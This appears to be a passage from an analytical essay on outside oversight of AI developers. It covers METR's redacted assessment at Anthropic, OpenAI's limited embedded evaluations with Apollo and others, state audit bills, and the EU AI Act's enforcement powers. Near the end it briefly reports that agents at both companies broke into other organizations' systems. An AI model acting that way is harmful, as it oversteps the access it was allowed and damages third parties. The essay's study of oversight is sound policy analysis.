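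METR, an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen, contradicted the company in public. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

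The second reason deserves some weight, because publishing the evidence here might cause the harm that METR warns about. But redacting it puts readers in the position of shoppers who trust a certifier without seeing its inspection files. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second group of experts would be most useful.

Anthropic's announced terms give METR no power to stop a training run or delay a release. METR influences the company by making it answer in public. After the reports, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had reason to care what investors read about it.

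### Narrower terms at OpenAI

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Its access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

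A further rule limits when Apollo can publish what those employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, for instance in the system's records, or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not repeat what the engineer said.

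Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.

OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. A developer that has made two promises can ask the public to judge it by the easier one, and no body exists to decide which applies.

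Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. An evaluator's right to describe its own limits, which Apollo calls meta-transparency, helps outsiders judge its access. It does little to give the findings influence, because OpenAI can read a critical report and continue as before. OpenAI can also decline to invite Apollo back when the four months end.

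### Audits that a law requires

State legislators have drafted rules that would take some of these choices away from developers. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state registry in which AI auditors would have to enroll, with a way for people to report misconduct. A registry would give the public some information about who is auditing, which the accord does not, but it would not by itself change who picks or pays the auditor.

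In its original form, SB 813, another California bill of that year, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defense in some injury lawsuits. This is close to the Label Rouge system, except that certification would bring legal protection instead of a higher price. If developers could choose among several certifiers, though, the certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient.

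Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so a developer will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by letting an evaluator's contract run out. It may still be able to look for a friendlier auditor, unless strict independence rules prevent that.

### The European Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning those large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

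Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a model's provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. These are formally requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A large developer has more to lose from a restriction than from a fine. One with a turnover of €30 billion might take €6 billion of that in the EU and keep 30 percent as profit, or €1.8 billion a year. The largest possible fine would be €900 million, half a year's European profit, while a ban on all its models would cost it €1.8 billion every year. A startup with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover.

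The Commission has more authority than any other overseer here, but it is an outside authority, as it was for Galileo, rather than the center of a hybrid. Developers did not hand decisions to it, and they cannot withdraw from its oversight while they sell their models in Europe.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from companies and others, is closer to a hybrid arrangement. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

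An overseer can also have authority but lack timely information. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The Commission may therefore learn late about a problem that METR's staff, who have no power to give orders, could have noticed during training.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the overseer | What the overseer sees | Can it stop anything? | Can the developer leave? |
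|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each developer chooses; no rule on payment | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No | Yes, without penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR's donors pay | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | No | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses | Agreed models, periods and employees | No | Yes, after four months at the latest |
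| European Commission | The Commission appoints its own experts | Models on the EU market, possibly with source code | Yes, within the EU | Only by leaving the EU market |

### Seats for customers and the public

The AI arrangements have no seats for the people an accident would hurt, whereas outsiders such as consumer associations and distributors held a majority on the boards of the French label certifiers. The independent committee in the accord consists of the developer's own directors.

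Consumer representatives could not read a training log, but a mixed board that included them could still choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. No evaluator's income would then depend on pleasing the company it was assessing. If each of the six signatories paid in $10 million a year, the board would have $60 million to distribute. Label producers financed their certifiers in a similar way, through fees and commissions.

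The French certifiers' legal trouble over production plans and fixed prices is a warning for such a board. AI developers that used their regular meetings to agree on when to release new models would invite the same suspicion, even if their aim was safety. Amodei's call to slow the pace of development makes this a practical problem, because an agreement among competitors to slow down may be hard to distinguish from an agreement to limit supply.

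### Need, competition and politics

A summer of attacks that nobody had planned showed that every developer faces high uncertainty. Dependence is much lower, because a developer can train its models without its competitors' help and could replace one evaluator with another, although the new team would need weeks to learn its systems. Ménard's 2004 summary links uncertainty without much dependence to contracts rather than strong central authority, which fits both the accord and the evaluators' agreements.

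The companies' dependence on one another cannot explain why they answer to the Commission in Europe, since both that dependence and their models are largely the same on both sides of the Atlantic. The difference is political, as the Trump administration encouraged the industry to police itself, while European legislators had written binding rules two years earlier.

Competition helps explain the limits on what evaluators may publish. A developer fears losing know-how, as many alliance partners in Gulati and Singh's study did, but the evaluator has few secrets of its own to protect, so the developer keeps control instead of sharing it with a joint body. Shortly before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become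 more open. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's dependence on METR had changed, so public pressure is a more likely reason for the new openness.

The difference in METR's access at the two companies is also hard to explain by how much each needs METR. It has employee-like access at one and a more limited assignment at the other, OpenAI, although both build similar models and both had agents break into other organizations' systems. OpenAI describes its agreements as a first phase, so the gap may close. Pressure to match a competitor would be enough to close it, even if OpenAI needed METR no more than before.
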